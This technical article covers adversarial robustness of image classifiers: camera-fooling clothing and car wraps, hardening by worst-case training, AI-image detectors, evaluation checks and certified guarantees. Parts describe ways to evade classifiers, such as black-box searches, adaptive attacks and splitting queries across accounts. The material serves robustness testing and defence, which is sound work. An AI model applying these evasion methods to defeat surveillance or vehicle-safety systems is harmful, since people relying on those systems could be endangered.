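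The video therefore shows that a Flock camera can miss a fully covered car, but not that the pattern caused it to. Plain film over the body and windows might have worked as well, especially since windows helped detectors recognise Di and colleagues' Peugeot. A single success is also weak evidence, because a wrap that works on only one pass in 20 will sometimes work on the first try. A better test would be to drive the car past the camera 30 times each with no wrap, with plain film over everything and with the pattern over everything, by day and at night.

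Carscoops' report includes no response from Flock. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that after the Italian brand Cap_able published a video of its anti-recognition clothing, the face-recognition company NtechLab replied that its software had detected every face in the video. That result covers only NtechLab's software, so it doesn't show that Cap_able's own tests were wrong.

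Independent tests of similar products are small. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, one reviewer walked past a shop-bought camera. Products from two clothing brands prevented detection. A pair of glasses still triggered the camera's alert but defeated an iPhone's face recognition. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security writer Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

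Swearingen keeps noRecognition's best patterns offline so that camera operators can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from testing them. He also has a financial interest in the results. His crowdfunding campaign for the clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, though he says the money will pay for fabric, cameras and computing.

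### Privacy and safety

Swearingen says he wants to let people opt out of tracking, and that he felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow him. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) supports this concern, citing data reviewed by the news site 404 Media that show US police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people rather than cars. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

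In *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026), the campaign group DeFlock The USA objects that these networks record every passing vehicle, whether or not anyone suspects the driver, and that most communities adopted them with little public debate. But it warns that camera-fooling shirts could give people a false sense of security, and recommends requesting public records and speaking at local meetings instead.

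Police use detection software to find vehicles and people of interest in far more video than officers could watch. A pattern that worked reliably would hide suspects as well as protesters from the software, but a person watching the footage could still easily pick out a brightly patterned car.

UC Irvine (2025) reports that cheap attacks can make traffic signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and make others detect signs that don't exist, which can lead to speeding or sudden braking. Clothing meant to fool only surveillance cameras could create a similar danger, because self-driving cars also use person detectors. A car that relies on cameras alone might fail to brake for a pedestrian wearing it, while a car with radar or lidar has another way to detect them.

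## Retraining the model on what the search finds

Hardening a model means changing it or its training so that fewer transformations fool it. Usually, the model's owner does this by repeatedly searching for failures and training the model on them. For the road-sign classifier, the tester searches for altered training signs that fool the network and asks people to discard any they can't read. The tester then adds the remaining failures, with their original labels, to the unaltered signs in the training set and retrains the network. Finally, the tester runs a new search against the retrained network, using signs kept out of training.

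The new search matters because retraining can fix the old failures and leave others next to them. It also has to be thorough, because a weak search can make the problem look nearly solved. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 86% under gradient search and 80% under worst-of-10, but 59% when they tried all 775 points of their grid.

### The min-max objective

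The loop can also run inside training, with a small search before every update. Ordinary training chooses the network's weights, w, to minimise the average loss on unaltered images. Hardening instead minimises the average of each image's highest loss:

**minimise over w: (1/N) Σ max L(f_w(T(xᵢ; s)), yᵢ), where the max is over all s in S**

The inner part, the max, is the search described in earlier sections. The outer part is ordinary training, which holds the setting from the search fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that setting. In the bicycle example, the inner search would pick the photograph turned by 20° and dimmed to 0.7, with a loss of 1.17. After the update, a different setting may be the worst one, so the program has to search again the next time it uses the photograph.

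Solving the inner problem exactly takes too long. An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient. If both passes take the same time, trying 775 settings before each step makes training take about 388 times as long.

### Worst-of-10 training and voting

Engstrom and colleagues replaced the exact search with random sampling. Each time an image came up in training, their program tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training take about six times as long.

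They also tested a vote, which leaves the network unchanged. The program makes several copies of the incoming picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of its width. The network labels each copy, and the program returns the most common label. The last row of the table shows the vote combined with training on a wider range of rotations and shifts, up to 40° and about 13% of the width.

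| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, full grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 3% | 76% | 31% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90% | 59% | 66% | 33% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91% | 69% | 76% | 53% |
| Worst-of-10 and a vote | 93% | 77% | 75% | 56% |
| Worst-of-10 on a wider range and a vote | 93% | 82% | 73% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations alone produced most of the improvement and added almost nothing to the training time, so they are a sensible first thing to try. On ImageNet, they raised accuracy at one random setting from 63% to 69%, but worst-case accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Random training lowers the average loss over the settings, but a network with a lower average loss can still fail on most images at a few settings each.

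The vote works because the network misclassifies most images at only a few settings, so slightly moved copies usually get the right label. Wider training probably helps on CIFAR-10 because an attacker's 30° and the vote's own 15° can add up to 45°, well outside the standard training range. But voting cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 80%, and the ordinary MNIST network's worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%. It also multiplies the computation needed to classify each image by the number of copies.

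### Penalising changed answers

Worst-of-10 training rewards the network for getting the altered picture right. Yang and colleagues added a second aim, that the network's confidences should stay the same when the picture moves. Their objective adds a penalty to the loss:

**loss on the altered image + λ × Σ p′ ln(p′ / p)**

Here p is the confidence in each class on the original image, p′ is the confidence on the altered one, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of confidences match. Suppose a two-class network is 90% confident in "bicycle" on the original and 60% confident on a rotated copy. The network still predicts "bicycle", but the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. With λ = 1, this raises the loss on the rotated copy from 0.51 to 0.82.

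With worst-of-10 training, the penalty increased accuracy on the full grid from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.4% to 92.7% on SVHN, the house-number photographs. It added little to the training time. Yang and colleagues chose λ using accuracy on the test grid, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. However, the penalty helped over a wide range of λ.

Training with the penalty and only one random draw per image takes less computation and works nearly as well. Its CIFAR-10 figure was 73.5%, higher than that of worst-of-10 training without the penalty. It also beat a network with built-in tolerance of quarter turns, which reached 71.6% after training on random rotations. Raising the number of draws from 10 to 20 took about three times as long for a comparatively small gain.

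Gradient search was more useful for training than for testing. Training with five gradient steps per image and a version of the penalty gave 78.9% on CIFAR-10, the best result in the main comparison. A search that misses the worst setting can apparently still supply useful training examples, because training repeats the search each time it returns to an image, while a test does not.

### Reinforcement learning to choose the training images

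Worst-of-10 restarts its search on every image, so it doesn't use earlier results to predict which transformations will be hard for the network. A policy could learn from those results. However, the best-known attempts to learn training transformations aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test images rather than worst-case accuracy.

Such a search can require a lot of computation. The one in *AutoAugment* took 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. Its agent generated about 15,000 sets of transformations for each dataset. To score each set for CIFAR-10, the program trained a small network from scratch on 4,000 photographs and measured its accuracy on others.

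The learned set of transformations worked better than random ones. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet had an error rate of 2.6% with the learned set and 3.1% on average with randomly generated sets. But the same paper says that reinforcement learning was chosen "out of convenience" and that evolutionary methods or random search could work just as well.

In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) then removed the agent. For each training image, their program picks N operations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at the same strength, M. The tester chooses only N and M, which shrinks the search space from about 10³² possibilities to about 10², small enough for a grid search. On CIFAR-100, for example, they tried two values of N and four of M.

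On CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet reached 97.3% accuracy with RandAugment and 97.4% with AutoAugment. On an object-detection task, RandAugment came within 0.3 points of AutoAugment after trying six settings, while AutoAugment had used about 15,000 GPU hours. On EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet network, accuracy was 85.0% with RandAugment and 84.4% with AutoAugment. Cubuk and colleagues found that larger networks and larger training sets need stronger transformations, which likely explains this gain, since AutoAugment had tuned its strengths on a small network with little data.

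RandAugment's random choices did well even though AutoAugment's randomly generated sets did not. AutoAugment's sets fixed a few combinations of transformations for the whole of training, whereas RandAugment draws new ones for every image and tunes their strength. Variety and strength therefore seem to matter more than the exact combination.

*Adversarial AutoAugment* brought back the agent but reversed its reward, which is now the network's loss. At each training step, the program makes eight copies of the batch, alters each with a different set of transformations from the policy, and trains the network on all eight. This training supplies the losses, so no separate search is needed. On ImageNet, the method tries eight sets in each of 120 passes through the data, for a total of 960, compared with AutoAugment's 15,000.

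A policy trained to produce high loss could ruin the images, so the designers kept the transformations moderate in strength. The policy chose stronger changes as training went on but still used mild ones.

The table compares results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Entries marked "about" are estimates from the 160 GPU hours that one ordinary training run takes.

| Training transformations | Accuracy on unaltered images | GPU hours, including search |
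|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 160 |
| AutoAugment | 77.6% | 15,160 |
| RandAugment, if the grid has eight settings | 77.6% | about 1,280 |
| Eight copies, standard transformations | 77.3% | about 1,280 |
| Eight copies, random sets | 78.3% | about 1,280 |
| Eight copies, Adversarial AutoAugment | 79.4% | 1,280 |

Comparing the three rows with eight copies separates the effects. Of the 3.1-point gain over standard training, about one point came from using eight copies and a better learning schedule, one from random variety, and one from the policy learned by reinforcement learning. The comparison between the random and learned sets is fair because both received equal training. The twelvefold reduction in compute time relative to AutoAugment is less certain, since AutoAugment's hours were estimated for an older graphics chip.

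The policy also seems to adapt to the network it trains with. A Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the replayed ImageNet policies had an error of 2.45%, compared with 1.90% when the policy was learned alongside the network.

All these figures are for unaltered images, so they don't show whether a learned policy raises worst-case accuracy more than worst-of-10 does. Cubuk and colleagues also left open how RandAugment affects robustness. A tester could compare the learned policy with worst-of-10 on one classifier by training a copy with each for the same number of GPU hours, then running the same full sweep on both copies.

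### How hardening goes wrong

A network can learn to handle the particular way the search transforms images without becoming robust to the transformation in general. For example, a CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on rotations with the empty corners filled in black scored 60% on a full grid with black corners but only 41% with mirrored ones. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 57% and 53%, respectively. A tester should therefore vary every incidental detail of the transformation code during training and reserve at least one variant, such as real background, for the final test.

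Hardening can also lower accuracy on ordinary images. Training on randomly rotated and shifted photographs cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 66%. The resulting network did better on photographs altered this way than on unaltered ones, presumably because its training included few unaltered ones. The loss was avoidable, since the worst-of-10 network lost no accuracy even though it was also trained only on altered photographs.

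Yang and colleagues proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy on unaltered images if every allowed transformation preserves the label and training data are unlimited. Their results only partly fit the theory. On SVHN, where house numbers already appear at many angles, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.5% to 96.1%. On CIFAR-10, the same method lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 90.4%. The theorem no longer applies if the limits on transformations are so wide that the network has to learn from images with wrong labels.

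The third problem is that hardening rarely protects against changes left out of training. Engstrom and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network against pixel-level changes, but it scored 6% on the grid of rotations and shifts, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 80%. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their methods out of training sets, as noRecognition does with its strongest patterns.

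### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors that separate AI-generated images from real photographs need hardening more than most classifiers, because many rely on faint traces that compression and shrinking can erase. Websites and messaging apps routinely do both to pictures.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (September 2026) tested five detectors without retraining them for the test. When JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 30, the accuracy of one detector, GAPL, fell from 91.3% to 74.7%, and that of another, DDA, fell from 85.0% to 70.5%. The paper's own detector, CuRe, fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. A detector that withstands one common change may still fail under another. Halving the size of the pictures left GAPL at 92.7% but reduced DDA to 75.4%.

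Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report results before and after hardening in *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*. (The first author is a different Yang.) They trained only a small classifier on top of DINOv2. They paired each training image with a copy, which they compressed, blurred or shrank half the time. Two penalties discouraged differences between the paired images, one in DINOv2's internal features and one in the final confidences. The last column shows B-Free, an earlier detector built on the same version of DINOv2.

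| Test images | Before | After | B-Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.2% | 85.3% | 90.1% |
| JPEG quality 70 | 56.8% | 72.5% | 84.8% |
| JPEG quality 30 | 52.3% | 69.5% | 80.1% |
| Shrunk to a quarter of the width, then enlarged | 57.7% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of eight kinds of damage | 64.0% | 73.1% | 82.5% |

Compression had made the original detector almost useless, since guessing would score 50%. Hardening recovered much of the loss and lowered the score on unaltered images by less than one point.

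The penalties probably contributed little to the improvement. DINOv2's weights stayed fixed, so a penalty on its features could not change anything that training adjusted. Yet the version with only that penalty raised average accuracy under compression from 54.1% to 70.7%. Training on damaged copies most likely caused the gain, and the original detector had probably not trained on any. The penalty on confidences, which resembles the one in the rotation experiments, did slightly better at 72.9%. B-Free treated damaged copies as ordinary training data and did better still, although all of its 86.5 million weights were also trained and it examines five crops of each picture.

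The test may also overstate the hardened detector's robustness, since every compression quality, blur strength and size in the test had appeared in training. Other results show that a detector's advantage can disappear under heavier compression. *FAIR* (2026) trained a detector called PatchCraft with an added method that discourages reliance on fine texture. Accuracy at JPEG quality 95 rose by 18.55 percentage points, but at quality 50 the new version did worse than the old one. *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (October 2026) reported a detector with a higher average than its rivals over 14 kinds of damage, 92.1% compared with 91.7% for GAPL. It fell behind GAPL and DDA on half-size pictures and at JPEG qualities below 80, which are common online.

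Training a detector on the right kinds of image damage can matter more than how well it does on clean images. *REALIS* (2026) scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing. Many scored close to 0.5 after the images had been processed. The detector DMID did better on clean images than a rival tuned on REALIS's own data, but on processed images it fell to 0.63 while the rival still scored about 0.76.

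File formats can distort both training and testing. In GenImage, a widely used collection, the real pictures are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, which have no compression damage. A detector can then learn to treat compression damage as a sign that a picture is real. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) explains that compressing training images at random prevents this. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found one detector that seemed to improve when the test images were heavily compressed. First saving all the images at the same JPEG quality halved the apparent improvement, so a tester should do this before measuring anything else.

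*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, which used 294,500 images, with fakes from 42 generators. The organizers damaged half of the test images with random chains of one to five changes, drawn from 36 types in all. They used different types for the training, validation and test sets to try to keep detectors from learning which changes to expect. One team still looked through the validation images and added three kinds of damage it found there to its own training.

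The teams relied on large and varied sets of training images. Ant International trained on about a million images at four levels of damage, from none to six changes in a row. Its final system combines two networks that together have 14 billion weights, and it processes 2.21 images a second on one large graphics card. At that speed, a 775-point sweep takes nearly six minutes per picture, so hardening can make the next round of testing far slower.

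In these examples, the damage is chosen at random rather than by a learning agent. *FeatDistill* (2026) comes closer to the loop described above, because its training set includes images made by targeted attacks on detectors. It also adds many kinds of ordinary damage and images from newer generators, so the effect of the attacks is hard to isolate.

### Defences aimed at the search

The owner of an online service can also make the classifier harder to search without changing it, most simply by limiting queries. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need almost seven years to make the 2.46 million in the lowest estimate for training Domico and colleagues' agent. But a limit does little against simple searches such as worst-of-10, which needs only ten queries per image.

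A service can also look for near-duplicates. It stores a short fingerprint of each recent picture and flags any account that sends many pictures with similar fingerprints, as a search over one photograph does. The fingerprint has to stay similar when a picture is rotated or cropped, or the service will miss searches over those transformations. The service also has to allow for innocent repetition, such as a fixed camera filming a parked car. An attacker can respond by using several accounts or mixing searches on many photographs. Neither defence affects someone who designs a printed pattern using their own copies of open models, since the camera's operator never sees those queries.

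The third option is to hide or randomise the confidences. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this against a reinforcement-learning agent that changes up to 32 pixels of a 32-by-32-pixel road-sign image. The agent trained with PPO for about 24 hours under each of four conditions, seeing the label alone, the label with its confidence, all the true confidences, or the label's true confidence with random numbers for the other 42 classes.

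More information helped the agent early in training, but the advantage faded. By the end, the agent's success rates against each model differed by only one or two percentage points across the four conditions, at about 74% for ResNet18, 73% for MobileNetV2 and 83% for DenseNet121. Hiding or randomising scores slowed the agent but had little effect on its final success rate.

Randomised scores helped the attacker on a few kinds of sign. They gave the agent its highest success rate, by at least one percentage point, in four of the 43 classes on MobileNetV2, two on ResNet18 and one on DenseNet121. The largest gain was in one MobileNetV2 class, where the agent's success rate was about 16 points higher than with true confidences and up to 30 points higher than with labels alone. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as a kind of adversarial training for the agent, because it had to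 learn attacks that work despite the noise. The affected classes on MobileNetV2 also had visually noisy pictures.

This result is a warning rather than a general rule, because the study appears to use one training run per condition. With 43 classes and three networks, some gaps of a point or two would arise by luck, though a gap of 30 points is harder to attribute to luck. The experiment also understates the effect of hiding confidence scores, because the agent's reward never used them. The agent gained 10 points for a wrong label, lost 1 for each change and lost 10 for running out of changes. An agent such as RLAB, whose reward is computed from the confidence scores, would lose its main signal if the service returned only labels.

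Owners should switch off all these defences when they test their own model. A query limit or a noisy score can stop a search from finding errors without removing them, so the measured worst-case accuracy would be too high.

### Correcting the picture instead of the model

Some owners can't retrain a classifier, for instance because they bought it as a sealed product. *REST* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) helps such a classifier by reversing the usual goal of reinforcement learning in this field. Its agent receives a distorted picture and warps it until the classifier becomes more confident. Each action sets seven numbers (one rotation, two scales, two shears and two shifts), and an episode lasts at most ten steps.

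During training, the reward comes from c, the classifier's confidence in the correct label. For each step it is

**ln(1 − c before) − ln(1 − c after) − 1**

Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% earns a reward of 2.3 − 1 = 1.3, while raising it from 50% to 60% earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The agent therefore learns to make large corrections in few steps. In use, the correct label is unknown, so the program stops when the classifier is confident enough in any label.

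| Test images | Classifier alone | With REST |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotated | 69.3% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, rotated, scaled, sheared and shifted | 18.0% | 85.1% |
| SVHN, rotated | 60.0% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotated | 51.6% | 74.3% |

Trained on only 1,000 distorted digits, the agent reached 97.0% accuracy on rotated MNIST, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary network trained on the same digits. It also coped fairly well with combinations of changes missing from its training. On these, REST did better than a spatial transformer network, which learns to straighten its own input, when training covered fewer than 12 of the 16 combinations, but worse when it covered 12.

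The gains are large, but the experiments measure accuracy on random distortions, so an attacker who searches against the agent and classifier together might still find many failures. CIFAR-10 accuracy also remains well below the classifier's 93.8% on upright pictures, and Kim and colleagues do not report accuracy on upright pictures that pass through REST. Using the classifier's confidence to guide the agent is also risky, because if the limits allow a half turn, the agent can rotate a 6 until the classifier labels it a 9 with high confidence.

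REST also lacks a comparison with a simple baseline that tries ten random warps and keeps the one that makes the classifier most confident. This baseline needs no training and uses no more queries than REST's longest episode. A tester considering REST should first compare it with this baseline and with the vote over rotated copies, which also works on a black-box classifier.

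## What it shows when a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. As Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues explain in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), either the model is robust or the search was too weak to find errors that exist. A failure is easy to confirm because anyone can send the altered sign to the classifier, see the wrong label and ask a person whether the sign is still readable.

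If a search finds errors on 300 of 1,000 signs, worst-case accuracy on those signs is at most 70%. The true value could be much lower, and a stronger search can only reduce this upper bound. Usually nobody can compute the exact value. *RobustBlack* (2024) states that computing it for pixel-level changes is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means no known method can do it efficiently in general.

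If 1,000 independent random draws find no error on a sign, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of settings fool the classifier. A learning agent's 1,000 trials don't support such a bound, because each choice depends on earlier ones and the trials may all fall in one small region of the search space. An agent's failure to find errors is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same result from random search, unless the tester has separate evidence that the agent works.

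### Defences that looked strong

Most of the evidence about weak searches comes from research on pixel-level changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how attackers evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial images, then defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Those seven had hidden their gradients without becoming robust. A later group defeated all 13 defences it examined. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and add that a search without gradients is often enough to defeat a defence.

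The successful attacks were usually adaptive, meaning that the attackers designed them for the particular defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, against a defence that gives every class a dummy partner, so a ten-class network has twenty outputs. Training steers adversarial images of dogs towards "dummy dog", which the program then translates back to "dog". AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, lowers the score of the correct class until another class scores higher. With this defence, that other class is usually the correct class's dummy, so the final answer is still right.

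AutoAttack left one such defence with 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues reduced this to 29.52% with an attack that lowered the scores of the correct class and its dummy class together. Adapting the attack mattered more than the amount of computation. In another comparison, the adapted attack left 35.60% accuracy after 100 steps, while AutoAttack left 56.80% after about 4,900.

The same mistake could occur in a search over transformations. Suppose the road-sign classifier can also answer "unsure", which makes the car slow down. An agent rewarded for lowering confidence in the correct sign may learn to always produce "unsure" and never find the settings that make the classifier read a 30 as an 80. The tester should reward the agent only when the system reports a wrong sign, and should run the search on the complete system, including any voting, image correction or rejection step.

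Defences that alter a classifier's scores are especially relevant to black-box search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best of these, and that adaptive attacks in black-box settings remain largely unexplored. Some defences do resist adaptive attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), PAD withstood one that easily bypassed another defence, SAC. The paper's explanation is that PAD's complexity makes its gradients hard to use. But PAD's resistance could also mean that the attack was too weak, so a search without gradients would be a useful further test.

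Designing an adaptive attack used to require an expert. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real-world defences in its collection. Current models are much stronger, so testers can now reasonably ask a model to write an adaptive attack, and so can attackers.

### Checks on the search

The first check is to plant a weakness and see whether the search finds it. If the code simply returns a wrong label whenever the transformation settings fall inside a small box, the test is unfair to any search that learns from its results, because nothing in the loss would lead it towards the box.

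Zimmermann and colleagues plant a more realistic weakness. They make many mildly altered copies of one image and a few copies altered as much as the limits allow. They then replace the network's last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart, leaving the other layers unchanged. The new classifier gives a different answer for the strongly altered copies, so an error certainly exists within the limits. For road signs, the mild copies could use the middle half of each parameter's range, and the planted failure could combine a 10° turn with strong dimming and blur.

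The original searches failed this test for 11 of 13 published defences. To pass, a search had to find the planted error at least 95% of the time. One search found it only 4% of the time, and it had a bug that let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the search passed the test, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

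One recommended way to set the test's difficulty is to start with the hardest version and ease it until the search nearly always succeeds, then give random search about the same number of queries. If random search does almost as well, the test is too easy or the search is poor. For a learning agent, this comparison also shows whether training has helped. Passing doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, though. One flawed search passed because the test doesn't detect its kind of error. The search tried to move the network away from its predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes.

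Next, the tester should run several different methods, each with several random seeds, and count an image as a failure if any run fools the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends this image-by-image scoring. If two searches each leave 80% accuracy but fool the classifier on different images, the combined accuracy is 60%. The same guide lists a gradient-free search beating a gradient-based one as a warning sign. This doesn't apply to rotations and shifts, where random sampling normally beats gradient-based search.

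The third check is to raise the search budget until the results level off. Doubling the number of trials should then barely change the classifier's accuracy, and a larger budget should never make the search worse. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that in the original tests of a defence called Sabre, 100 attack steps caused fewer errors than one step, which should have alerted its designers to a problem.

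A curve can be flat even when failures exist. A gradient search stuck on a low peak stops improving however long it runs, and random search improves slowly when failures are rare. If one setting in 10,000 fools the classifier, random search has a 10% chance of finding an error after 1,000 draws and an 18% chance after 2,000. Widening the limits deliberately also helps check the test code. At a brightness factor of zero every sign is black, so if accuracy doesn't fall to the level of guessing, the code is faulty.

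The fourth check compares the search with a full sweep on fewer images or parameters, so the tester can count the failures the search missed. The report should include the number of training queries as well as test queries, because an agent may need to run tens of thousands of attacks before it saves more queries than its training used.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. If a search finds errors on 30% of images and a certificate covers another 50%, worst-case accuracy lies between 50% and 70%. The remaining 20% of images are undecided.

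VeriVis can give a guarantee only where it can try every distinct picture. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG to cover a continuous range, such as every angle of an ordinary rotation. For each pixel, DeepG finds a straight line that stays below the pixel's value at every angle and another that stays above it.

Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit through rotations from 0 to 45°, or about 0.79 radians. DeepG first samples a few angles:

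| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then fits the closest line on or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. But the pixel's value might dip below this line between the samples.

The second step therefore finds how large such a dip could be. DeepG calculates a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. If, for example, the gap changes by at most 2 per radian, then across an interval 0.01 radians wide it stays within 0.01 of its value at the midpoint. DeepG checks midpoints and keeps splitting the intervals where a large dip is still possible. In the example, the largest dip is at most 0.08 plus a tolerance of 0.02. The third step lowers the line by that total, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, so that it never rises above the pixel's value at any angle.

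A separate program, the verifier, passes the bounds for all pixels through the network layer by layer. It calculates the lowest score for the correct class and the highest score for each other class. If the correct class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, no angle in the range can change the label. Otherwise the result is undecided, because the bounds also include images that no rotation produces.

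The next table shows results for small convolutional networks, as shares of the images they classified correctly before any change. The random search made 100 draws per image.

| Images and transformations | Random search found an error | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 5° with small changes of size, contrast and brightness | 0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |
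| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with slight shear | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, the search and the certificate together settle nearly every image. Combined transformations leave much more undecided, even within narrow limits.

Training also affects how many images DeepG can certify. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, it certified 12% of images on an ordinary MNIST network, 46.5% after training on random shifts, and 77% when training also included pixel-level attacks. Certification took much longer on larger networks. On one with 312,000 neurons, it took 528 seconds per image for rotations of only 2° either way.

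### Certificates from random transformations

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies a vote over many randomly altered copies of the picture instead of a single answer. Hardening uses a similar vote, but in *TSS* the margin of victory also provides a guarantee.

Suppose the program shifts each copy sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and 97.7% of copies get the correct label. If an attacker first shifts the picture by 60 pixels, the whole cloud of copies moves by two standard deviations. In the worst case, every error lies in that direction, and their share rises from 2.3% to 50%, which is just enough for a tie. Any smaller shift leaves the vote unchanged. With σ for the standard deviation and p for the correct label's true share of the votes, the guaranteed distance is

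**σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The program can only estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and accepts a 0.1% chance of error.

This reasoning works when two changes in a row equal one larger change, as with shifts or brightness. Rotating twice blends pixels twice, so it differs slightly from one larger rotation. For rotation and scaling, TSS instead tests closely spaced settings and adds random pixel noise to the copies at each one. The result of the vote at each setting then stays the same under a certain amount of pixel change. TSS proves that the picture changes by less than that amount before the next setting, so the result also covers the settings in between, which an ordinary grid leaves unchecked.

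TSS was the first method to certify a meaningful share of full-size ImageNet photographs against such attacks. An ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of the 500 unaltered test photographs.

| Transformation | Ordinary network under attack | TSS, unaltered images | TSS under attack | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% either way | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
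| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 46.2% | 72.6% | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Rotation, up to 30° | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, up to 30% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

For brightness, TSS greatly increases accuracy under attack and lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only about two points. For rotation, it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 28 points, and its accuracy under attack is about the same as the ordinary network's. But the ordinary network's 37.0% is only an upper limit, while TSS's 30.4% is guaranteed apart from the small statistical risk.

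Certifying one ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. At 1,000 seconds each, 500 photographs would take nearly six days. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, so the deployed system has to classify many copies of every picture.

### Newer certificates and their limits

Recent work has made DeepG's approach much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to use during training. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) then replaced DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. This version, Super-DeepG, certified 65% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, on a network that was 74% accurate on the unaltered images. It took 1.9 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for DeepG,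 partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card.

Super-DeepG also handles Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 pixels wide, but it certified only 18% of them for rotations of up to 5°. It certified 13% on a network trained for certification, and that network classified only 26% of unaltered images correctly. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify systems that find runways during landing, but extending the method to object detectors is still future work.

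Other recent certificates cover changes with no simple formula, such as weather or facial features. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to represent them, while earlier methods used image generators. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) extends smoothing to variations within a learned set of realistic images, and tests it on faces, segmentation and matching pictures with text. These guarantees cover only the changes as modeled, and how well they carry over to real fog or faces depends on how accurately the prompt or generator represents them.

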